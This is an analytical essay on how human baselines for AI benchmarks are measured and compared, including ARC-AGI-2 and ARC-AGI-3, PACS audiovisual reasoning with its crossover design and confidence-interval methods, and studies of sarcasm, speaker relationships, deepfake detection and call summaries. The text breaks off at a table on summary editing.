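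The human scores usually cited for ARC-AGI-2 and the previous version, ARC-AGI-1, measure different things. ARC-AGI-2's 100% reflects a solvability rule, while the 97% and 98% cited for ARC-AGI-1 are the individual scores of two people who took its private test, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains. This complicates comparisons between the versions. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* concluded that human performance had stayed within about 5% from one version to the next, and ARC Prize (2025) had itself announced that the new puzzles kept "the same relative ease for humans."

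A fairer comparison would use averages for both versions. The forum critic cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. That average is close to the 60% reported for ARC-AGI-2, but the two studies recruited and paid people differently, so we can't tell from these averages whether the puzzles are equally hard. Solving times suggest that ARC-AGI-2's are harder. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports solving times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 5 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

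Whether people or machines are ahead on ARC-AGI-2 now depends on the choice of human baseline. The best competition entry on the private set scored 24.03% in 2025, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system scored 91.25% in December 2026. That system is almost nine points behind people if 100% is taken as the human score, but about 16 points ahead of even the highest reported human average, 75%.

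### Hard puzzles or ambiguous ones?

The forum critic offers two explanations for the low average. Some puzzles may have several equally valid solutions, so finding the accepted one is partly luck. Or the puzzles may be fair but difficult, and solving them may depend on happening to have the right idea. The critic thinks the second is more likely, and notes that more than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers.

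ARC Prize acknowledges that some of its puzzles are ambiguous, in some cases deliberately. It allows two attempts mainly for this reason, though the second attempt also gives some protection against accidental ambiguity and errors in the data. If a puzzle has two equally good solutions, a perfect solver has a 50% chance of giving the expected one on the first attempt and is certain to give it by the second. With three such solutions, the chance is 33% on the first attempt and 67% by the second.

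The at-least-two rule does little to filter out such puzzles. If nine people all see three equally good solutions and each picks one at random, at least two of them will pick the expected solution 86% of the time. With two attempts each, the chance rises to 99.9%. Meeting the rule shows that people can reach the expected answer, but not that the examples rule out the others.

A system scored 91.25% in the 2026 competition, which is some evidence against widespread ambiguity. If a quarter of the puzzles had three equally good solutions, even a perfect solver with two attempts would average only about 92%, so it is unlikely that many more than a quarter are this ambiguous. The system might, however, have learned from the training puzzles which kind of solution the designers prefer, as BERT probably learned the labeling habits behind QQP. Still, difficulty seems to explain most of the human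 failures better than ambiguity does.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions as well as successes

For its next benchmark, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it, and many games had six or more successful players. This rule is stricter than ARC-AGI-2's because finishing part of a game isn't enough. The designers also required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, so two people are very unlikely to have finished a whole game by luck.

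Participants again had 90 minutes and received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed through the games and often abandoned the hard ones. The designers excluded these sessions, saying the participants had misunderstood the incentives. But skipping hard games is a sensible way to earn more bonuses, so these participants may have understood the incentives well. Excluding them does no harm when testing whether a game is solvable, but it would raise an estimate of the typical participant's success rate.

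The human baseline for scoring models on each level is the median number of actions used by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished. To score a model on the level, the designers divide this baseline by the number of actions the model used and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can't score above 100% on a game.

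A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 isn't the average person's score either. The baseline for each level excludes people who never finished it, so if only two of ten people finish, the baseline comes from those two. The score is also capped at 100%, which lowers the average. Someone who finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while someone who finishes in half the baseline number scores 100%. Their average is 62.5%, even though they are proportionally equally far from the baseline.

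Models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. In December, Faisal reported 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with preserved reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

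The standard setup is useful for ranking models from different companies because it treats them alike. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves seems fairer for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

### Getting easy questions right every time

The at-least-two rule is generous because failures don't count once two people have succeeded. If nine people each had a 90% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two would almost always solve it, but all nine would do so only 39% of the time. Some benchmarks now apply the stricter rule to models, requiring them to succeed on every attempt.

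*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 simple questions, in 136 families of four closely related ones. In one question, models count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another they name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They average 85.8% when they have to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four questions in a family.

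Kelly and colleagues used review tags to select questions that are easy for people. The first question in each family had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. These tags record a judgment about the questions, which is weaker evidence than a measured human score. At least one of five models also had to get each of these questions wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on models' known weak spots, and a test built from questions that people sometimes get wrong would make people look less reliable too.

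Even careful people would lose points under a consistency rule. Someone who is right 97% of the time and makes independent slips would get four questions in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. We would therefore need human scores under the same rule to tell whether the models, at 85.8%, are less reliable than people.

Human scores on other supposedly easy tests are a reason for caution. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, reports an average of 83.7% for nine people without specialist knowledge. If every question were equally hard for everyone and errors were independent, they would get four questions in a row right only 49% of the time. If their errors were clustered so that each group of four was either all right or all wrong, the figure could be as high as 83.7%. We can't tell from the average alone which figure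 is closer to the truth.

Researchers can measure people's consistency directly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a study in which 150 people in the United States answered questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality in original and reworded versions. The study used the share of answers that stayed the same as a baseline for models, because rewording can slightly change a question's meaning and therefore people's answers. These questionnaires have no correct answers, so the baseline measures only consistency, but the same design would work for questions that have them.

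Repeating a question word for word works less well with people than with models. A model can start each try with no memory of the last one, but a person may remember their earlier answer and repeat it. Rewording the question each time and spreading the versions out among unrelated questions would make this less likely.

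## PACS: the same questions with and without sound

Memory also interferes with measuring how much sound helps people understand a video. Someone who answers a question with the sound on and then again with it off still remembers what they heard. PACS (Physical Audiovisual CommonSense) avoids this by having different people answer each question in the two conditions.

A PACS item consists of two clips, each showing a person handling an object, and a question about which object better fits a purpose or description. A question might ask, for example, whether an old T-shirt or a plastic box would be better for cleaning up a watery mess. The clips average 7.6 seconds. The dataset has 13,400 items built from 1,526 clips and 1,377 questions, so the same clips and questions appear in many items.

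Sound can reveal what an object is made of when its appearance is misleading. One item pairs a plastic lemon with a ceramic vase. Yu and colleagues note that, without sound, a viewer could mistake the lemon for squishy foam and the vase for painted plastic, and wrongly conclude that the lemon would break more easily.

### The crossover design

For the human test, Yu and colleagues drew 243 random items from the held-out validation and test sets. They divided the items into two sets, A and B, and ten raters into two groups of five. One group answered set A with sound and set B without it, and the other group did the opposite. Each item therefore received five answers with sound and five without, and they took the majority answer in each condition.

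This is a crossover design, in which every group works under both conditions. Its advantage is that a difference in ability between the groups largely cancels out. Suppose that sound adds 6 points to anyone's score, that the two sets are equally hard, and that group 1 is 4 points better than group 2:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 98% with sound | 92% without |
| Group 2 | 88% without | 94% with sound |

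The average is 96% with sound and 90% without, which gives the correct difference of 6 points. If group 1 had answered everything with sound and group 2 everything without, the difference would have been 98 − 88 = 10 points. With the groups swapped, it would have been only 2 points. A difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out in the same way, because each set contributes to both averages.

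The two sets also had no clips in common, so a rater could not hear an object in one set and then recognize it in a silent clip in the other.

The design can't remove every source of bias. If group 1 had poor headphones, its score would fall on set A but not on the silent set B, making sound seem less useful than it is. Practice could also distort the comparison if both groups began with the same condition.

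Yu and colleagues chose the raters from workers who had already qualified to match questions with clips for the dataset, not from the general public. To qualify, workers had to get more than 80% of practice items right and then give written justifications for their answers to ten more questions. None of the ten raters had worked on the clips they saw in the test, but they had learned the task from the same instructions as the people who produced the reference answers.

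### People gained more from sound than models did

The table compares the raters with the models that Yu and colleagues trained on PACS. Merlot Reserve processes video, sound and text. CLIP takes one frame from each clip as input, and AudioCLIP takes the frame and the sound. The late-fusion model combines the outputs of separate image, video, sound and text models.

| | With sound | Without sound | Gain |
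|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of five | 96.3 ± 2.1 | 90.5 ± 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Merlot Reserve (Large) | 70.1 ± 1.0 | 68.4 ± 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Merlot Reserve (Base) | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 64.0 ± 0.9 | 2.6 |
| AudioCLIP / CLIP | 60.0 ± 0.9 | 56.3 ± 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Late fusion | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.6 | 2.5 |

(The paper prints the human gain as 5.9, but its two scores differ by 5.8. Some of the models' gains also differ from the printed scores by 0.1, probably because of rounding.)

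Adding sound removed about 60% of the raters' errors but only about 5% of the best model's. Even so, hearing explains little of the human lead, because people without sound still scored 20 points higher than the best model with sound.

The ± figures are 90% confidence intervals for people but standard deviations across five training runs for models. The standard deviation measures how much a model's score changes when it is trained again, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test items. For a model that scores 70% on the 1,164 test items, a 90% interval that includes this uncertainty would be about ±2.2 points, roughly twice the printed figure.

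As on GLUE, the human scores are majority votes but the models' scores are not. If all items were equally hard, the votes would correspond to individual accuracies of about 83% with sound and 76% without, a gain of about 7 points. Even if the raters' errors overlapped heavily, the typical rater probably gained more from sound than the models did.

### Calculating the intervals

Yu and colleagues report percentages that match 234 correct answers out of 243 with sound and 220 without. The calculations below use those counts and don't appear in the paper.

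The usual formula for a confidence interval around a percentage is

p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed score, written as a fraction, and n is the number of items. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical amount by which the score would vary between random samples of n items. The multiplier z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. This is often called the normal formula because it assumes the variation follows a normal, or bell-shaped, curve.

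With sound, p is 234/243 = 0.963, so the standard error is √(0.963 × 0.037 / 243) = 0.0121. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of 2.0 points. The same calculation gives 3.1 points for the silent condition. These nearly match the published margins of 2.1 and 3.1 points.

The normal formula works poorly for small samples and for scores near 100%, where many human baselines fall. If a panel gets 49 of 50 items right, its 95% interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, which includes impossible scores. If it gets all 50 right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the panel never makes mistakes.

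The problem is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, which may be too high or too low. Wilson's formula, published in 1927, instead considers every possible true accuracy and keeps those from which the observed score is at most z standard errors away. Each possible accuracy has its own standard error. Solving for the lowest and highest accuracies that pass gives

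[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6% for 49 correct out of 50, and from 92.9% to 100% for 50 out of 50.

For PACS, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 93.1% to 98.0% with sound and 86.2% to 93.6% without. The interval with sound extends 3.2 points below the observed 96.3% but only 1.7 points above it. Scores vary more from sample to sample when the true accuracy is 93% than when it is 98%, so the true accuracy could plausibly be further below the observed score than above it.

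*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies using the normal formula for large samples. PACS has 243 items, near the upper end of that range, and the choice of formula changes the interval's limits by less than one percentage point.

### Why overlap is the wrong test

Yu and colleagues cite the lack of overlap between the two confidence intervals as evidence that sound helps people. At 90% confidence, the lower limit with sound (94.2%) is above the upper limit without sound (93.6%). But the 95% Wilson intervals overlap between 93.1% and 93.6%. Most of the difference between these results comes from the higher confidence level, since 90% Wilson intervals would not overlap either.

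Two 95% intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference. For independent scores, the margin for the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins, because it is unlikely that the score with sound is too high and the score without sound is too low, both by their full margins. The margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. With the normal formula, the 95% margins are 2.4 and 3.7 points, which add up to 6.1, but the margin for the difference is √(2.4² + 3.7²) = 4.4. The intervals overlap because the observed difference of 5.8 points is smaller than 6.1, but the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level because it is larger than 4.4.

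A better analysis would also pair the results by question, since both conditions used the same questions. Miller recommends this for comparing two models, by calculating the difference between their scores on each question. When answers are marked only right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947.

The test ignores items with the same result in both conditions, because they don't show which condition is better. If sound made no difference, each remaining item would be equally likely to favor either condition. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

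The vote was wrong on 9 items with sound and on 23 without. The published scores don't show how many items were wrong in both conditions, but the number must be between 0 and 9. If it is 0, sound helped on 23 items and hurt on 9. The p-value is then 0.020, the probability that 32 coin flips split at least as unevenly as 23 to 9. The table shows how the result changes if some of the errors were shared.

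| Wrong in both conditions | Right only with sound | Right only without sound | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 9 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 17 | 3 | 0.003 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The p-value is therefore at most about 0.02, regardless of how the errors were shared. If the items are independent, this is fairly strong evidence that sound helped.

If sound had helped people about as much as it helped the best model, Merlot Reserve, they would have answered about four more of the 243 items correctly. The same test could not detect a gain that small. Even if sound helped on four items and hurt on none, the p-value would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125.

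### The bootstrap, and items that go wrong together

The bootstrap estimates the same kind of uncertainty by redrawing the data many times. For PACS, the simplest version works as follows:

1. List the 243 items and record whether the vote was right with sound and whether it was right without.
2. Draw 243 items from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
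3. Calculate the score with sound, the score without sound and the difference between them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval for the gain from sound.

Keeping both results for an item together preserves the pairing that McNemar's test uses. The bootstrap also gives an interval for a single score. For the score with sound, the interval runs from about 93.8% to 98.4%, close to the Wilson interval. Like the normal formula, though, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when the data contain no errors.

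The calculations so far also assume independent items, but many PACS items share clips. In one pair, viewers could mistake a ceramic object for painted wood or metal. A group that makes this mistake without sound may get several questions about the object wrong, such as how heavy it is, how easily it breaks or whether it would burn. Five errors of this kind are much weaker evidence about PACS as a whole than five errors on unrelated objects.

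The validation and test sets contain 2,356 items on 453 pairs of objects, about five per pair. Each clip appears in three pairs. In a random sample of 243 items, a typical item would share at least one clip with two or three other items.

The usual solution is to redraw whole groups. In step 2, the program would draw pairs of objects instead of single items, and include every sampled question about each pair. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method, redrawing each question together with all its paraphrases. For PACS, drawing pairs still wouldn't account for clips that appear in more than one pair. A stricter version would treat all items connected by shared clips as one group, though this could leave only a few large groups.

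*evalci* (2026), a software library for analyzing model evaluations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for related answers. The effect on PACS depends on how often errors on related items occur together, which the published scores don't show.

In an extreme case, the 243 items would come in groups of three, and all three items in a group would always have the same result. They would then provide only as much information as 81 independent items. The standard errors would be √3, or about 1.73, times as large, and the p-value of 0.020 in the least favorable case would rise to about 0.15. If the correlation between results within each group were a more modest 0.2, that p-value would be about 0.04. The evidence that sound helped these raters is therefore good but not overwhelming.

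### Variation between raters

All of these intervals treat the raters as fixed, as most intervals around human baselines do, so they don't account for how differently ten other people might have scored.

The individual answers would allow a rough check. Each rater answered one set with sound and the other without, so a gain from sound could be calculated for each. If these ten gains had a standard deviation of 6 points, after adjusting for any difference in difficulty between the sets, the 95% margin for the average gain would be about 4.4 points. That margin would also include some of the uncertainty from the choice of items, since each rater answered only about 120 items in each condition.

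This check measures the gain in individual accuracy. The gain in majority-vote accuracy is harder to assess, because all the votes came from just two panels of five people. Redrawing the five raters within each group would give a rough estimate, but five people are too few to show how much raters vary in general. Statistical models that treat raters as a sample need larger panels for the same reason.

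### How the choice of clips and questions affects the scores

Yu and colleagues chose videos in which sound was likely to matter. They began with ASMR videos, in which people tap, squeeze and scratch objects close to a microphone. Software removed clips with talking, music or silence. Two annotators then examined 6,700 of the remaining clips. For each clip, they first looked at a single frame, chose the materials they thought the object was made of, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Then they watched the whole clip with sound and answered again. The clip was removed if their answer stayed the same and their confidence didn't rise.

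The filter kept only 1,526 clips, or 23%. It excluded common objects that people can recognize at a glance, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to require both sight and hearing. But this also makes sound look more useful than it would be for a random selection of clips.

It is hard to say how much more useful the filter made sound. The annotators compared a single frame with a full clip that had both movement and sound, so some clips may have passed because of the movement alone, which raters in the silent condition also saw. Comparing each clip with and without sound would have favored sound more directly.

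If sound made no difference for the discarded clips, and the two clips in an item contribute equally to the gain, the gain across all 6,700 clips would be 23% of 5.8, or about 1.3 points. This is a rough lower limit, and the true gain is probably higher, because sound may help with some of the discarded clips and annotators also removed clips for other reasons, such as blurriness. For clips like the original 6,700, a gain between 1.3 and 5.8 points therefore seems plausible, even before allowing for sampling error.

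The model results also suggest that the filter matters, because Merlot Reserve gained most from sound on items with objects made of unusual materials, and the filter made such items more common.

Yu and colleagues also filtered the questions. Annotators wrote questions for 242 pairs of objects, and the researchers then assigned 13 of those questions to each of the other 2,047 pairs, which made about 26,600 new combinations. Annotators could reject a combination as irrelevant, for example if both objects were equally bad answers. Each remaining item stayed in the dataset only if three annotators, including the original one, gave the same answer. The finished dataset has 13,400 items, so annotators must have rejected as irrelevant, or disagreed on, about half or more of the new combinations.

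Requiring agreement makes the reference answers more reliable. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they all agree on the right answer 72.9% of the time and on the wrong answer 0.1% of the time. But this requirement also makes the test easier for later raters, and it can widen the gap between scores with and without sound because the annotators could hear the clips.

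A simplified example with three kinds of candidate item shows both effects. Suppose that on 60% of the items, everyone is right with or without sound. On 10%, each person has a 95% chance of being right with sound but can only guess without it. The other 30% are ambiguous, so people's answers and the labels are effectively random with or without sound. The filter keeps all of the first kind, 86% of the second and 25% of the third.

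| Majority vote of five | With sound | Without sound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate items | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| Items with three matching answers | 95.1% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

Here the filter raises the score with sound by 10 points but the gain from sound by only 0.6, because it removes mostly ambiguous items, which lower the scores with and without sound equally. The proportions are invented, but they suggest that the agreement rule could have had a large effect on the 96.3% score and a much smaller one on the 5.8-point gain.

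The effect on the gain from sound would be larger if sound sometimes misled people. When a misleading sound causes annotators to disagree, the item is dropped, which removes evidence that sound can lower accuracy. When it misleads all of them, their mistake becomes the reference answer, and later raters who judge correctly without sound are marked wrong.

The reference answers are human judgments, and some of them are questionable. One question asks whether a plastic object or a small piece of styrofoam would take longer to decompose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two take about the same time, but say that human annotators can confidently choose based on size. A rater who knows more about decomposition may have no reason to prefer either answer.

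Yu and colleagues kept the clips and items they filtered out, so a follow-up study could measure these effects directly. New raters could answer questions about a random sample of those clips, with and without sound. But for items that failed the agreement rule, researchers would first need to establish the right answers another way, such as by identifying the objects' actual materials.

### Later results on PACS

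The ten raters from 2022 appear to be the only people who have taken PACS as a human baseline. Qi, Lv and Ma (2025) report newer model results in *Robust Disentangled Counterfactual Learning for Physical Audiovisual Commonsense Reasoning*: 65.7% for Google's Gemini, 55.7% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL and 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Always choosing the more common answer would score 50.4%. Their own best system reached 66.5% using written descriptions from another model. All of these scores are below the 70.1% that Merlot Reserve achieved in 2022, although they describe their method as state of the art.

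Zong and Sun (2023) also developed a model for the task, but they withdrew their paper, *McOmet*, after admitting that it contained copied material. Its scores shouldn't count as evidence of progress.

Qi and colleagues' system scored 65.3% with video and sound and 59.0% when trained on video alone, a gain of 6.3 points from sound, which is close to the human gain. But another table in the same paper lists 64.4% for what appears to be the same method with video alone, which would reduce the gain to about one point.

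Models have since gained more from sound on other benchmarks. *OmniReasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-Plus, which received only the visual material, with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also received sound and scored 4.9 to 15.8 points higher on four existing audiovisual benchmarks. Part of that gap may come from other differences between the two models. Testing one current model on the same 243 items with and without sound would match the PACS human test more closely.

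## Film descriptions, sarcasm, speaker relationships and summaries: when sound or picture helps people

Sound raised people's scores on PACS by about six points, but the effect of sound or picture varies widely between tasks. In *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data* (Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues, 2016), people filled in missing words in descriptions of film clips. In *MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025), they judged whether remarks on German television were sarcastic. In *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), raters judged whether two speakers knew each other, and in *Beyond Transcripts* (Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026), people summarized phone calls.

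| Study | Items | People | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharaj and colleagues | 569 sentences | 3 per sentence in each form | Sentence alone 30.2%, with clip 68.7% |
| Scott and colleagues | 155 remarks | 12 in total | Transcript 86.1, audio 87.9, silent video 68.6 (macro-F1) |
| Guan and colleagues | 50 conversations | 27, nine per form | Transcript 70.6%, audio 67.8%, both 72.2% |
| Chaparala and colleagues | 13 phone calls | 18 in total | Transcript 0.38, audio 0.19 (share of key facts, before editing) |

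### Guessing a missing word

Many films have a spoken description of the action for blind viewers. MovieFIB, the test that Maharaj and colleagues built from these descriptions, removes one word from each, as in "She ____ her head". The film clips last about five seconds. Three workers chose each missing word from a searchable list, and a word chosen by at least two of them became the human answer. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of the three answers at random.

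Seeing the clip raised the human score from 30.2% to 68.7%. If all items were equally hard and workers never chose the same wrong word, these vote-based scores would correspond to individual accuracies of about 25% and 55%.

Even with the clip, the vote was wrong on nearly a third of the items, partly because only the exact word counts. Maharaj and colleagues asked workers to rate the reference answers, and the workers called about 80% perfect, 11% sensible but not quite right, and 3% nonsensical. One of the answers rated nonsensical was "eyes" in "He eyes her", a use some workers may not have known.

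A model given only the sentence scored 34.4%, slightly better than people given the same input. The 95% Wilson interval for the human score is about 27% to 34%, so the model's lead is barely larger than sampling error would explain. But the human score combines the votes of three workers, so the model was probably further ahead of a typical worker.

Maharaj and colleagues attribute the model's lead to the style of the descriptions. Film professionals write them, and their habits create patterns that a model can learn from nearly 300,000 training examples. Workers who don't know the style may miss these patterns. Consistent with this explanation, the text-only model scored only 20.7% on a separate set of items after training on a tenth of the data.

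A low human score from text alone therefore shows how much people can get from the text without having studied similar material, not how much information it contains. The models, by contrast, made little use of video, which raised their accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 38.5 for people.

People may also know more than the researchers give them. Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *TVQA*, tested workers on multiple-choice questions about clips from six popular television shows. With five options, random guessing would score 20%, but workers who saw only the questions and options scored 32.6%. Lei and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge of the shows. Workers scored 62.0% with the video, 73.0% with the subtitles and 89.4% with both. (The video was presumably silent, since subtitles would otherwise have added little.)

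They conclude that people need both the pictures and the dialogue to answer correctly. That is true of the test as a whole, but the average scores don't show that any single question requires both. People scored 29.4 points higher with the video than with the question alone, 40.4 points higher with the subtitles, and 56.8 points higher with both. Because the first two gains sum to more than the third, these scores would be possible even if every question could be answered from one source alone. To find questions that require both, researchers would have to look for those that people usually miss with either source alone but answer correctly with both.

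### Hearing sarcasm

The German remarks come from four satirical shows and last about nine seconds on average. Three raters judged each remark from video with sound, and their majority vote became the reference answer. Raters also judged the remarks from a transcript, sound alone or silent video.

The human scores are macro-F1 scores, the unweighted average of the F1 score for sarcastic remarks and the F1 score for the rest. They cover the 155 remarks, out of 214, on which all three raters who had video with sound agreed, so the score for video with sound is 100 by construction. In the other forms, people scored about four points lower on all 214 remarks than on the 155.

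Scott and colleagues conclude that people get their most reliable cues from audio. But people scored only 1.8 points higher with audio than with transcripts, a difference of about three remarks. Each score would have a 95% margin of about five points, even before counting uncertainty from the choice of raters. The reference answers may also favor audio slightly, because the people who set them had heard the remarks.

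The evidence that silent video is harder is much stronger, since people scored more than 17 points lower with it than with a transcript. This isn't surprising, because silent video removes the words as well as the tone of voice. Picture quality may also have lowered the scores. According to the instructions, raters received the silent videos in reduced quality and the videos with sound in high quality, but the researchers checked that facial expressions and gestures were still visible.

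How models compare with people also depends on whether they are given transcripts or audio. On transcripts, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 87.8, slightly above the human score of 86.1. On audio, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the researchers chose, scored 66.8, about 21 points below the human score. A benchmark that used only transcripts would have made models seem as good as people at recognizing spoken sarcasm.

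### Do the speakers know each other?

Guan and colleagues used recordings of two people talking in person. Nine raters read transcripts, nine listened to the audio, and nine had both. In each group, three raters judged each of 45 conversations and all nine judged the other five, so each group gave 180 answers.

The paper reports accuracy and macro-F1, and only one pair of whole-number counts fits both scores for each group. These reconstructed counts show how often raters correctly recognized strangers and familiar pairs.

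| Form | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Correct answers, strangers | Correct answers, familiar pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 70.6% | 57.8 | 14 | 113 | 0.206 |
| Audio | 67.8% | 62.8 | 28 | 94 | 0.340 |
| Both | 72.2% | 65.4 | 25 | 105 | 0.225 |

Raters who heard the audio correctly identified strangers twice as often as those who read a transcript, but they also mistook more familiar pairs for strangers. (This assumes that all three groups had the same five conversations with nine raters.) The speakers knew each other in 37 of the 50 conversations, so raters can get high accuracy by usually answering "familiar". Macro-F1 weights strangers and familiar pairs equally. Audio therefore gives lower accuracy than a transcript but higher macro-F1.

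The same choice affects the comparison with models. With audio alone, all six methods that Guan and colleagues tested with OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 scored 74% to 78% on accuracy, above the listeners. But the methods' macro-F1 scores, at 49.0 to 56.9, were below the listeners'.

Raters also had to identify the speakers' relationship, such as friends or coworkers. On the familiar pairs, all three groups were right only about 30% of the time.

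*Krippendorff's alpha* measures agreement between raters by comparing how often they disagree with how often they would disagree if the same answers were shuffled at random among the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Suppose 75% of all answers are "familiar". Two answers picked at random would differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. If two raters who judge the same conversation differ 30% of the time, alpha is 1 − 30/37.5 = 0.20, about the level of the transcript group. If they differ 25% of the time, alpha is 0.33, about the level of the audio group. In this example, the gap between the two alphas comes from a difference of only five percentage points in how often raters disagree.

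Alpha also works when some items have more raters than others, as they do here. But it doesn't use the reference answers, so raters who make the same mistake raise alpha. The audio group had the highest alpha and the lowest accuracy.

Guan and colleagues suggest that laughter, hesitation and the timing of replies give listeners shared evidence that a transcript leaves out. The sarcasm study offers some support. On a similar scale, its raters' agreement was 0.68 for audio, 0.53 for transcripts and 0.31 for silent video. But alpha was only 0.225 for raters given both audio and a transcript, and adding a transcript should not undo the effect if tone and timing do make people agree more. The sarcasm researchers suggest that raters may have become less certain when the words and the voice conflicted.

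Nine raters per form are too few to settle these questions. Each rater gave 20 answers, so even if all raters were equally good, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The 95% margin for the difference between two groups would also be about 10 points, and wider if the raters differed in ability. The largest difference in accuracy was 4.4 points.

The difference in recognizing strangers is larger, but a few people could have caused much of it. Each rater judged only about five conversations between strangers, so two listeners who answered "stranger" almost every time could account for about half of the 14 extra correct answers. Every rater worked with only one form, so differences between the groups don't cancel out as they did in the PACS crossover. The researchers acknowledge that the same problem affects the alphas.

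### When pictures mislead

In a much larger study, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues asked people to distinguish real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. They assigned the format of each speech separately. In the first experiment, 501 recruited participants judged up to 32 speeches each, half of them fabricated. Accuracy was 57% with transcripts, 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and 86% with video and sound.

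Sound helped much less when the fake voices were better. In a later experiment with 1,006 people and computer-generated voices, accuracy was 58% with transcripts, 65% with audio and 74% with video and sound. The advantage of audio over a transcript shrank from 24 points to 7. Other changes may have contributed, since participants no longer learned after each answer whether they were right, and fabricated speeches no longer made up half of the total.

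Another experiment shows that additional material can lower accuracy. Groh and colleagues paired real footage of 16 speeches with either the politician's own voice or an actor's. The 206 participants had to say which voice they were hearing, with or without the picture. The table combines the effects the paper reports.

| Voice | Audio only | Audio with real video |
|---|---|---|
| The politician's | 75.6% | 84.4% |
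| An actor's | 84.8% | 74.9% |

The picture made people about nine points better at recognizing the real voice and about ten points worse at recognizing the actor's. Overall accuracy was about 80% either way, so it doesn't show that the picture made participants more likely to believe the voice was real. They answered "actor" 45% of the time with the picture and 55% without it.

### Rereading and replaying

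The phone calls in the summary study lasted about five minutes. To measure how informative the summaries were, Chaparala and colleagues had a language model list up to 30 key facts from all the summaries of a call and then check how many each summary supported. Summaries written from a transcript supported 38% of the facts on average, and those written from audio supported 19%.

The audio summaries were also about half as long, so they contained roughly as many facts per word as the readers' summaries, though they left out more of the call. Listeners could skip back and forth in the recording, but the effort of doing so may explain why they included less. A reader can find a detail in a transcript at a glance, while a listener has to remember roughly where it came up and play that part again.

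Sharma, Shon and colleagues (2024), in *Speech vs. Transcript*, had also found that people write shorter and less informative summaries from audio than from transcripts. But the audio summaries tended to be more factually consistent with the recordings, according to *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of research on speech summarization. The survey also notes that most human evaluations of speech summaries use only transcripts, so the evaluators can't judge whether a summary reflects intonation or pauses.

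The gap closed when other people edited the summaries. In each round, a new editor worked with the same form as the original writer.

| Stage | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.19 | 0.38 |
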